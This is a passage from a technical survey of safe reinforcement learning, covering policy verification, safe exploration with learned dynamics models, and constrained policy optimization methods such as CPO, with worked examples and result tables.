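*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks of a single decision from checks of a whole run. A single-decision check proves that the network never chooses a bad action for any input in some region, such as all sensor readings within a given error. This problem is NP-hard even though it covers only one decision.

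The yearly competition for such tools gives an idea of the range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe problems with networks of these sizes:

| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor's controller | 275 |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 |
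| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million |

These are the sizes teams attempted, and a tool may fail on some of the problems. Size is only part of the difficulty, since some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow just one pixel to change, while the control certificates must hold in every state of a bounded space.

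α,β-CROWN, one of the leading tools, left about 5% of 60,000 checks unfinished after 1,000 seconds each on image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, and 14% on the hardest network. Progress on small control networks has been faster. The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and the competition now allows just under two minutes for each.

The tools can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty verifiers.

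Proofs about whole runs are much harder, because the set of possible states can grow at every step. Marzari and colleagues call scalability the dominant bottleneck for such proofs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) attributes the poor scaling of older methods partly to their limited use of graphics processors, which newer tools exploit. According to Marzari and colleagues, verifying policies with memory and transformer policies remains an open problem, because their actions depend on long histories as well as the current input. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, because contributors shrank them to make verification feasible.

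So far, researchers have certified regions of weights only for even smaller networks. The policy network in Poisoned Apple has two hidden layers of 256 units, or about 73,000 weights. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied their boxes to text classifiers built on large language models, they certified only a final linear layer and kept the language model fixed.

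## Safety from a model of the dynamics learned on the way

VSRL, Revel and SafeAdapt need an engineer to describe the dangers before training begins. A learner can instead work out part of that description from data. It starts with a large set of possible *dynamics*, which are functions that give the next state for each state and action. It discards the functions that the data contradict and runs only policies that are safe under every function still in the set. If the true dynamics are in the set, every policy it runs is safe on the real system.

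Suppose the motor of the cart on its track has an unknown strength θ:

x′ = x + θu + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1

The engineer knows only that θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The policies are u = −kx, where k sets how hard the cart pushes back towards the middle. The cart can never leave [−1, 1] if θk lies between 0.1 and 1.9, so any k from 0.2 to 1.26 is safe for every possible θ.

The learner runs k = 0.5. At x = 0.8 the action is −0.4, and the cart moves 0.38 towards the middle. The disturbance accounts for at most 0.1 of any movement, so θ must be between 0.7 and 1.2. Every k from 0.143 to 1.58 is now safe. The learner can therefore try k = 1.5. This policy pushes harder, so one trial from the same place would determine θ to within 0.09.

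A policy has to be safe under every function the learner has not discarded. More data can only lead the learner to discard functions, so it can enlarge the certified set but never shrink it.

### A quantity that must fall

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to train a neural network policy. In that paper, a policy is safe in a given state if it brings the system from there back to a goal, such as a pendulum standing upright. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already shown how to learn the set of safe states by experiment, but for a fixed policy.

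The model is a Gaussian process, as in SafeOpt, but here it predicts the next state. For each state and action, it gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ. The theory requires a factor β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is always within βσ of μ, and this band defines the set of possible dynamics.

The proof of recovery uses a *Lyapunov function* v(x), which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. An example is the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. Suppose v falls at every step from every state where v(x) ≤ c, other than the goal. A system that starts in this set, called a *region of attraction*, then stays in it and converges to the goal. The proof only requires checking single steps, not predicting a whole trajectory.

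Let v(x) = x², and suppose that at x = 4 the model predicts a next state of 3.5 with an error of up to 0.6. The system might go to 4.1, where v is 16.8, up from 16, so the check fails. If measurements nearby reduce the error to 0.4, the worst next state is 3.9, where v is about 15.2, so the check passes and the region grows without any change to the policy.

A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the method checks the points of a grid and requires v to fall by an extra amount that covers the gaps between them. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to small systems. Each cycle then has four steps:

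1. Improve the network on the model's predictions, with a penalty where v might not fall enough.
2. Find the largest c for which v is certain to fall at every grid point where v(x) ≤ c.
3. Within that region, choose the state and action with the most uncertain outcome, among those whose worst outcome is still inside the region.
4. Drive the system there with the current policy, try the action, and update the model.

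The trial action only has to leave the system in a state from which the current policy can recover, even if it doesn't lower v, so the guarantee covers exploratory actions as well as the policy itself. If an update makes the region smaller, the learner can go back to the previous policy.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of this algorithm, the region eventually grows as large as it would for a learner that knew the dynamics inside the safe set to within a chosen error. This guarantee is a counterpart of SafeOpt's reachable optimum, but the practical version of the algorithm lacks it.

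They tested it on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to keep it from falling beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, and the best policy for this model could recover only from a small region. After 50 measurements, the estimated region was much larger and still lay inside the true one. The network, which had two hidden layers of 32 units, controlled the pendulum far better than the first policy, and the pendulum never fell during training.

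However, they set β to 2 because the theoretical value made learning slow. They explain that the decrease condition then holds with high probability for each state separately, but no longer for all states at once. The theorem requires the latter, so it does not cover this run.

### Sampling the possible dynamics

Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL) (Vignola and colleagues, May 2026) applies the approach to expected costs. Let C(π, F) be the safety cost that a policy π would have if F were the true dynamics. Ideally, the learner would run π only if C(π, F) ≤ d for every F in the Gaussian process's error band. But the band contains infinitely many functions, and finding the worst one is generally intractable.

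SBSRL replaces the band with a finite number M of functions, drawn at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts. The guarantee requires at least one of them to be close to the true dynamics. If a single draw has probability p of staying within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, then the probability that none of the M draws does so is (1 − p)^M, which is less than δ when M is large enough.

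The result comes from Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*. Older *scenario* methods assume that the true system is itself a random draw from the sampled distribution. Prajapat and colleagues need only a bound B on how irregular the model's error can be, measured by a norm that depends on the Gaussian process. In SBSRL's version,

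p ≥ exp( −n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)) )

where n is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With B = 3, δ = 0.01 and φ left out, one state variable requires 413 samples and four require about 300 million. Prajapat and colleagues found that 70 samples were enough for a pendulum for which they already had 36 measurements. For a car changing lanes, they used up to 20 million.

Sampling functions has an advantage over adding up the worst error at each step, because the latter allows the cart's motor to be weak at one moment and strong at the next, although θ is constant. In the lane-change example, one such method predicted a range of positions that grew too large to compute after 14 steps, while the sampled functions gave a usable range for 51 steps.

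### The two constraints

After each episode, SBSRL clips every sampled function to the current error band. If the truth is inside the band, clipping can only bring a function closer to it, so the close sample stays close. The safety constraint is

C(π, F_m) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every sample F_m

The reserve Δ_ζ covers the difference between the close sample and the truth:

Δ_ζ = ζ √n T² c_max / σ_w

Here T is the number of steps in an episode, c_max is the highest cost of one step, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the random noise in the dynamics. Noise reduces the reserve because it makes two similar functions harder to tell apart. Even so, the required ζ can be very small. With T = 100, n = 4, c_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, a reserve of 1 requires ζ = 0.000005, and a smaller ζ requires more samples.

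The second constraint makes the policy explore. SBSRL adds up the uncertainty σ that the model predicts along an episode and requires the total to reach a threshold. Among the policies that meet both constraints, it runs the one with the highest predicted return. If that policy already visits uncertain states, the exploration constraint has no effect. Many other methods instead add an uncertainty bonus to the reward, which requires tuning the size of the bonus.

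Vignola and colleagues assume a baseline policy with a positive margin Δ under every function in the initial error band. This is stronger than assuming that the baseline is safe on the real system, because the policy must also be safe under the other functions in the band. They suggest building the initial model from recorded data or a simulator.

The assumption also ensures that the learner always has a certified policy to run. Clipping keeps every sample inside the initial band, where the baseline's cost is at most d − Δ. SBSRL chooses ζ to make Δ_ζ smaller than Δ, so the baseline meets the safety constraint in every episode. If no policy meets both the safety and exploration constraints, the exploration constraint must be the cause.

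When that happens, SBSRL stops exploring, drops the exploration constraint and outputs the certified policy with the highest predicted return. By then the model has little uncertainty about any policy the learner could safely run, so its predictions of those policies' costs and returns are accurate to within a chosen ε. Its uncertainty about policies outside the certified set may still be large. The bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the bound by at least four.

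The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policies SBSRL runs in all episodes simultaneously satisfy C(π) ≤ d.

### The experiments with SBSRL

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. In all five runs of each task, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best return. A version that checked only the model's average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe, an earlier method that explores for a fixed number of episodes before it pursues reward.

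These runs used 30 samples, far fewer than the theory would normally require. They also drew a fresh random error at every step, so no single function lay behind a simulated episode, and the theorem doesn't cover this. A separate test compared this shortcut with two methods that draw whole functions:

| Task | Sampling method | Final return | Highest average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Functions drawn once, before learning | −190.3 | 0 |
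| Pendulum | New functions drawn each episode | −195.6 | 0 |
| Pendulum | Fresh error at every step | −185.5 | 0 |
| Cart and pole | Functions drawn once, before learning | −274.8 | 0 |
| Cart and pole | New functions drawn each episode | −275.1 | 0.006 |
| Cart and pole | Fresh error at every step | −274.8 | 0 |

The mean and spread for the one violation are consistent with a single run out of five exceeding the limit of 1.5 by about 0.03. The choice of method therefore made little difference on these tasks. All three methods also enforced the constraints through fixed penalties, which discourage violations but do not rule them out.

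The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so for larger problems Vignola and colleagues replace it with five neural networks and require the policy to be safe under each one. They used this version on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The safety cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact with the tyres.

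A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 transitions on the real car. SBSRL then trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved the reward and kept the average cost within the limit, while a version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs. Nothing guarantees that one of the five networks is close to the true dynamics, and Vignola and colleagues call this five-network version of SBSRL a heuristic.

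### SPICE: fewer violations, not none

SPICE, which Anderson and colleagues developed after Revel, needs no baseline policy and no prior model. It starts with a random policy, learns a model of the dynamics from experience, and then uses the model as a shield. Its definition of safe exploration exempts the first policy because that policy runs before there is a model to shield it.

The shield computes a *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition on the present that guarantees a given condition in the future. In an example by Anderson and colleagues, a car has speed v₀ = 0.9 and must not exceed 1. Each step changes the speed by 0.1 times the acceleration a, plus an error of at most 0.01. To keep the limit for two steps, the car must satisfy

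0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1

0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1

These simplify to a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the network proposes a₀ = 1, SPICE looks for the closest first action that some second action can follow safely. This is 0.9 if the car can brake slightly afterwards. (Anderson and colleagues give 0.8, which is correct if a₁ can't be negative.)

Real dynamics are rarely this simple, so SPICE approximates its model with a linear function around the current state and looks five steps ahead. The experiments used the ten tasks from Revel's evaluation. They compared SPICE with CPO and with a shield that uses a *critic*, a neural network trained to predict long-term danger. On road and noisy-road, no method had any violations. The other counts were:

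| Task | CPO | Critic as shield | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| acc | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| car-racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| mountain-car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| noisy-road-2d | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| obstacle2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| road-2d | 103 | 64 | 41 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than the critic. These figures average the ratios for each task, so the very low counts on mountain-car and obstacle strongly influence them. In total across all tasks, SPICE had 66% fewer violations than CPO and 44% fewer than the critic. Its returns were close to CPO's on most tasks.

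SPICE's safety theorem relies on assumptions that can fail. One is that the learned model is accurate to within a known error with high probability. Another is that the linear approximation is valid everywhere the system could go within five steps. Anderson and colleagues say errors in this approximation are a likely reason SPICE did worse than the critic on three tasks.

The third assumption is that the shield can always find a safe sequence of actions. This assumption can fail even with a perfect model. A car at 10 m/s that looks half a second ahead checks at most 5 m of road, but it needs 10 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². By the time the shield detects a wall, no action can prevent the crash. SPICE then switches to a simple backup controller, which has no safety guarantee.

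Looking further ahead doesn't always reduce violations. Anderson and colleagues found that on several tasks violations rose again at long horizons, because model errors accumulate until no sequence of actions passes the check. SBSRL avoids this problem by assuming a policy that is safe under the whole initial band, an assumption SPICE doesn't make.

### When the error band is wrong

Like a proof based on P#, these certificates fail if the true dynamics lie outside the assumed set. Suppose the cart's true motor strength θ is 1.6, just outside the engineer's range. The learner certifies k = 1.25, which sends the cart from 1 to −1, and the disturbance can then push it over the edge. A trial might not expose the mistake. An action of −0.4 could move the cart by 0.64, which puts θ between 1.35 and 1.85. This interval overlaps the engineer's range, so the learner narrows θ to between 1.35 and 1.5.

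With a Gaussian process, the corresponding risk is setting B too low or using a β that ignores B. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues studied this risk in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which looked at SafeOpt and its variants. These methods use the same kind of error band. As far as they knew, every implementation had replaced the theoretical β with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. GoSafe, for example, used 3.

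In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), researchers ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with β = 2, and 2,862 of the runs tried at least one unsafe setting. When they computed β from the theory, no run did, but they could compute it only because they had constructed the function and knew its norm. For a real system, they know of no practical way to derive an upper bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. They conclude that, as long as safety depends on such a bound, nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice.

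Vignola and colleagues reply that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, and that B makes this knowledge explicit as the largest allowed gap between the initial model and reality. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that their safety proof holds for any statistical model with valid error bands. Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives an engineer a way to check B.

Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on the Lipschitz constant, because an engineer can judge a rate of change more easily than an abstract norm. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates an upper bound on the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Such an estimate still needs assumptions about the function, because finitely many measurements can't rule out a narrow spike between them.

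## Bounding the next policy's cost from past data: Constrained Policy Optimization

A learner can also do without a model of the dynamics. Before running a new policy, it needs only that policy's safety cost, and the episodes already recorded contain some evidence about this. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) used such evidence to train neural networks under a limit on expected cost. Anderson and colleagues later compared its algorithm, CPO, with Revel.

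### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

Suppose a delivery robot's current policy turns into an alley with probability 0.1 and, once there, speeds with probability 0.1. Speeding has a safety cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so the policy's expected safety cost is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The learner is considering a candidate policy that doubles both probabilities. The candidate's true expected safety cost is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but the learner has no episodes from it.

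From the old episodes, the learner can estimate the *advantage* of each action, A_C(s, a). This is the expected further cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the expected further cost of following the current policy all along. CPO averages the advantages over the states that the current policy π_k visits and the actions that the candidate π would take there:

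Ĉ(π) = C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

Achiam and colleagues call this kind of estimate a *surrogate*. Dividing by 1 − γ converts an average per step into a discounted total, but the robot's two-step episode needs no discounting. Its surrogate is the current policy's cost of 0.01, plus 0.01 for more frequent turns into the alley and 0.01 for more frequent speeding there, which gives 0.03. This is 0.01 too low because it counts the extra speeding only on visits the current policy would have made. If the limit is 0.03, the candidate passes the check, but its true cost of 0.04 exceeds the limit by a third.

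The error grows quickly with the size of the change. If the candidate raises both probabilities to 0.5, the surrogate is 0.09 and the true cost is 0.25.

### The trust region and the bound

CPO therefore limits how far one update can move the policy. In each state it measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) ln( π(a|s) / π_k(a|s) )

and it requires the average of D(s) over the visited states to be at most δ. The policies that meet this requirement form the *trust region*. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01, which lets a probability of 0.1 rise to about 0.145. If both of the robot's probabilities rise that far, the surrogate is 0.019 and the true cost is 0.021. The idea comes from TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), an earlier method with no safety limit, which uses it to stop one bad update from ruining a good policy.

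In each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest surrogate return among those in the trust region with Ĉ(π) ≤ d. Proposition 2 of Achiam and colleagues bounds the true safety cost of the result:

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from making one decision with the new policy and then returning to the old one. The denominator contains a square because the agent makes changed decisions at each of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and each of them affects the states it visits over roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps.

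With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 140

If each step costs at most 1, however, the total discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound allows an excess of 140, so it doesn't rule out any policy. In the original experiments γ was 0.995, which makes the excess about 5,600 times ε, while the limits d ranged from 0.1 to 10.

Achiam and colleagues describe their guarantee as "near-constraint satisfaction" at each iteration. A certificate must prove C(π) ≤ d before the policy runs, but this bound allows C(π) to exceed d, even if only slightly. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.1, for example, the excess is at most 0.13 out of a maximum possible total cost of 10. An engineer could turn the bound into a certificate by aiming for d − 0.13 instead of d, but only if she had an upper limit on ε, which depends on the new policy's behaviour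 in every state, including states that no episode has reached. The trust region doesn't provide that limit, because it restricts only the average change over visited states.

The permitted excess doesn't build up over many updates, because the bound starts from d each time and not from the previous policy's cost.

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit. It adds to the surrogate cost a penalty proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, and requires the sum to stay below d. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the penalty is about 1,400 times that square root. A policy with a margin of 5 could then move by a divergence of at most 0.000013 if its surrogate cost stayed the same, about 1/800 of what CPO allows. Achiam and colleagues expected such steps to be too small in practice, so CPO uses the trust region instead of the penalty and does not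 guarantee that every policy stays within the limit.

### One update, step by step

A network has thousands of weights, so CPO solves a simpler problem close to the current ones. It treats the return and the safety cost as linear in the weights, and the KL divergence as quadratic:

maximise g·Δ, subject to C(π_k) + b·Δ ≤ d and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here Δ is the change in the weights, g and b are the gradients of the return and the safety cost, and H describes how fast the divergence grows in each direction.

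Take a policy with two weights, g = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0), and let H be such that Δ can have a length of at most √(2δ) = 0.141. Raising either weight increases the return, but raising the first also increases the safety cost. The best step depends on the margin:

| Margin d − C(π_k) | Step Δ | Predicted change in return | Predicted change in safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.100, 0.100) | +0.200 | +0.100 |
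| 0.05 | (0.050, 0.132) | +0.182 | +0.050 |
| −0.05 | (−0.050, 0.132) | +0.082 | −0.050 |
| −0.2 | (−0.141, 0) | −0.141 | −0.141 |

In the last row, the policy is so far over the limit that no permitted step can bring it back. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which lowers the safety cost as fast as possible and ignores the return. The policy is still 0.059 over the limit afterwards. Proposition 2 doesn't cover this case because it assumes that some policy in the trust region satisfies the surrogate constraint.

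The linear and quadratic approximations add their own errors, so CPO finishes with a *line search*, which shortens the step until the estimated surrogate constraints hold. This check reuses the episodes that produced the step, and it tests only the surrogate cost, so it can't detect a difference between the surrogate cost and the new policy's true cost.

### What estimation error adds

Proposition 2 also assumes that the learner knows all the averages exactly. In practice, CPO estimates the current cost, the advantages and the gradients from a batch of episodes, and the bound doesn't account for errors in these estimates. On Humanoid-Circle, one of the original tasks, a batch of 50,000 steps held about 50 full-length episodes, and the cost limit was 10. If the standard deviation of cost across episodes were 10, the estimated average would typically be off by about 1.4.

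A policy whose estimated cost is exactly 10 then has about an even chance of exceeding the limit. CPO tends to produce such policies because it moves right up to the limit wherever more cost brings more reward, whereas barrier methods stay some distance below it. Biased estimates can also lead to unsafe steps, as Achiam and colleagues found on the ant and humanoid tasks, where one way of estimating advantages greatly overstated the cost gradient.

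As partial protection, CPO constrains an inflated cost. A second network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and CPO adds this probability to the cost of each step. Because the addition is never negative, a policy that truly meets the limit on the inflated cost also meets the original limit.

### The experiments of 2017

In the Circle tasks, a simulated robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrower safe strip. In the Gather tasks, it earned reward for collecting apples and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it picked up. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, and their policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

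CPO kept the cost near the limit on all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit on the two point-mass tasks. A primal-dual method with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. On Ant-Circle, it roughly met the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the penalty weight could adjust. A fixed penalty was hard to set. On the same task, a coefficient of 1 led to massive costs, while with a coefficient of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward.

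These were good results for networks of that size in 2017, and later papers still use CPO as a standard comparison. But the curves are averages over five or ten runs, so a curve at the limit can combine runs that exceeded the limit with runs that stayed below it. On four of the five tasks, the main curves also show the inflated cost. In a separate comparison of the original costs, the inflation helped, and CPO came close to the limit even without it.

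### Releasing a policy only after a test

Past data can also support a stricter rule. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, keep running the old policy until the data show, with confidence 1 − δ, that a new one is at least as good as a baseline. (Here δ is a probability of error again, and has nothing to do with a trust region.) They call a policy safe if its return is no lower than the baseline's, so the rule protects against harm only as far as the reward accounts for harm. It works as follows:

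1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is at least the baseline's return. Otherwise, keep the old policy.

The learner must not use the test set to search for candidates. If it tested two candidates there, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of releasing a bad policy could reach 10%. If it tested thousands, a bad one would very probably pass by luck.

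The candidate has no episodes of its own, so step 3 uses *importance weighting*. The learner multiplies the return of each old episode by the weight

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_k(a_t|s_t)

which is large if the candidate would have been more likely than the old policy to take the recorded actions. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of J(π), provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. It accounts for changes in the states that the agent visits, which CPO's surrogate ignores, so it needs no trust region.

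The confidence level applies to a single release. For repeated releases, the original paper bounded the chance of ever releasing a bad policy by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ for k rounds, so a long run needs a much smaller δ in each round. With that adjustment, the rule covers every policy used during learning, as long as the environment doesn't change. A candidate never controls the system before it passes, and after a rejection there is always a policy to fall back on.

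### Why long episodes defeat the test

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate takes the first with probability 0.6. Each decision multiplies an episode's weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 100 decisions, a typical episode has a weight of 0.13, and fewer than one in 2,000 has a weight above 100. The average weight is still 1, but it depends heavily on rare episodes that a moderate batch may not contain.

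The average squared weight measures the damage. It is roughly the number of old episodes that provide as much information as one episode from the candidate:

| Candidate's probability for the first action | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 50 | 10¹⁷ |
| 0.80 | 22 | 2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³³ |

A valid lower bound has to account for rare episodes with large weights. Thomas and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, cap each weighted return at a number c, and subtract two allowances from the average. At 95% confidence, one allowance is about 8.6c/(m − 1) for m test episodes. With 50 episodes and a cap of 10, it is 1.8, which is more than the maximum return of 1, so even a perfect policy fails. A lower cap shrinks the allowance but discards most of the contribution from episodes with large weights. With either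 cap, the bound is far below the true return, so the test rejects good candidates as well as bad ones.

CPO's own updates would be hard to test this way. If an update uses its full allowance of 0.01 at each of the 500 decisions in an ant's episode, the average squared weight is at least about e⁵, or 148. The batches for the ant tasks held about 200 episodes, and with weights that large, they would provide only about as much information as one or two episodes from the new policy.

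On the mountain-car task, with a confidence level of 95%, the strict bound never allowed a new policy to be released with 50 episodes of data. It allowed an improvement with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the search for a candidate included a safeguard against overfitting. With 5,000 episodes, it allowed the release of an optimal policy. Thomas and colleagues also tried a bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty and is only approximately valid. In a version that repeats the procedure and collects new data with each released policy, this bound allowed improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Fewer than 0.6% of releases on mountain car were mistakes, and none were on a small grid world or on a task that chose advertisements using a large company's data. Because the repeated version reuses old test data, its formal guarantee ends at the first change of policy.

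*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the test directly to harm, requiring the upper confidence bound on a candidate's safety cost to be below the limit. The bound comes from a t-test, which treats the average weighted cost as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues found that rare large weights tend to make a t-test too cautious about returns. For costs, they tend to make it not cautious enough, because a batch that lacks the rare episodes with large weights underestimates the candidate's harm.

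The release rule is still used where episodes are short. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the same split between training and test data for single decisions, which involve no long product of weights. When the learned policy abstains, the method uses the baseline.

### Later trust-region methods

Recent successors to CPO keep its small steps but change the goal of each step. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) addresses problems where any harm is unacceptable, so d = 0. On these problems, CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps, which can trap it. Suppose an agent can earn a reward only in a room where one of two actions is harmful. While the policy still sometimes takes the harmful action, entering the room more often raises the cost. CPO therefore never lets the agent enter more often than it did at the start, even though a policy that always enters and avoids the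 harmful action would be perfectly safe.

SB-TRPO finds the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region and requires each step to achieve only a fraction β of it, which leaves room to improve the return. In finite problems with exact costs, Wagner and colleagues prove that the safety cost converges to the lowest achievable value and, if β is below 1, that the return converges to the best among the lowest-cost policies. This guarantees a trend towards safety, but not that every intermediate policy is safe. They assume training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting and do not address safe exploration.

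They trained both methods on seven simulated tasks for 20 million steps, with β = 0.75 and a limit of zero for CPO:

| Task | Episodes without harm, CPO | Episodes without harm, SB-TRPO | Return, CPO | Return, SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 99% | 0.96 | 7.5 |
| Point Push | 77% | 79% | −1.6 | 0.43 |
| Car Push | 93% | 71% | −1.4 | 0.53 |
| Point Goal | 86% | 68% | −1.5 | 2.4 |
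| Car Goal | 82% | 66% | −0.89 | 2.1 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 100% | 880 | 860 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 99% | 98% | −3.8 | 49 |

SB-TRPO usually learned the task where CPO did not, but at the end of training about a third of its episodes on the two Goal tasks still involved harm. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding other safeguards when the policy is in use.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, change the constraint. Their method, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds d. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ below d and standard deviation σ:

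Pr[ cost > d ] ≤ σ² / ( σ² + (d − μ)² )

The average cost must be seven standard deviations below the limit to bring the right-hand side down to 2%. About two would be enough if costs were normally distributed, but the larger margin is justified. On one task, the average ended up a median of 6.1 standard deviations below the limit. At that distance, a normal distribution would give about one violation in a billion episodes, but the measured rate was about two million times higher.

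Canary's theorem gives a bounded excess, like CPO's, with the same factor of (1 − γ)² in the denominator and no allowance for estimation error. Tangri and Calliess state that none of its updates guarantees the limit on the probability. Their experiments didn't discount costs, which corresponds to γ = 1 and makes the bound infinite. The table gives averages over the second half of training in 30 runs, with a permitted probability of 2%. A run counts as compliant if its own average met the 2% limit:

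| Task | Episodes over the limit, CPO | Episodes over the limit, Canary | Compliant runs, CPO | Compliant runs, Canary | Return, CPO | Return, Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0% | 100% | 203 | 81 |
| Point robot among hazards | 6.0% | 1.1% | 0% | 87% | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Icy lake | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7% | 87% | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Canary was more reliable than CPO, but its return was much lower on the first two tasks. The figures leave out the first half of training. In another test on the icy lake, Canary's early policies exceeded the limit in about a third of episodes.

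In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) look for a step that improves both return and safety. They train a network to estimate a policy's long-term *risk*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when violations come sooner or are more severe. If the direction that raises return conflicts with the one that lowers risk, they remove from each the part that opposes the other and add what is left of the two.

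In the two-weight example, treating the safety cost as the risk, a policy that is 0.2 over the limit would move as follows. The third step is scaled to the same maximum length as the first:

| Method | Step | Change in return | Change in safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, recovery step | (−0.141, 0) | −0.141 | −0.141 |
| SB-TRPO, β = 0.75 | (−0.106, 0.015) | −0.091 | −0.106 |
| Cone-constrained | (−0.054, 0.131) | +0.077 | −0.054 |

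Hao and colleagues prove that every such step raises the return and lowers the risk when the directions conflict, the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. They also show, under a further assumption, that the risk eventually comes within a chosen distance of its minimum and stays there. This is again a trend towards safety, which gives a safe baseline little protection. A policy with zero risk is already at the minimum, so its risk gradient is zero. The algorithm then follows the return gradient alone, and the next policy may be unsafe.

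In a braking problem, the cone-constrained policy stopped in time from all 15 starting states, with an average cost 1.05% above the optimum. CPO also stopped every time, but its average cost was 39% above the optimum. On four robot navigation tasks, 0.3% to 4.9% of the cone-constrained policy's episodes in the last tenth of training had violations, compared with 4.8% to 50% of CPO's. CPO limits the expected cost, so an episode with a violation doesn't necessarily break its limit. The largest gain was on CarGoal, where the cone-constrained policy had a violation rate of 0.5% and a return of 28.6, compared with 47% and 12.7 for CPO. On RacecarGoal, it had a lower violation rate than CPO but also a lower return, 13.9 against 17.7.

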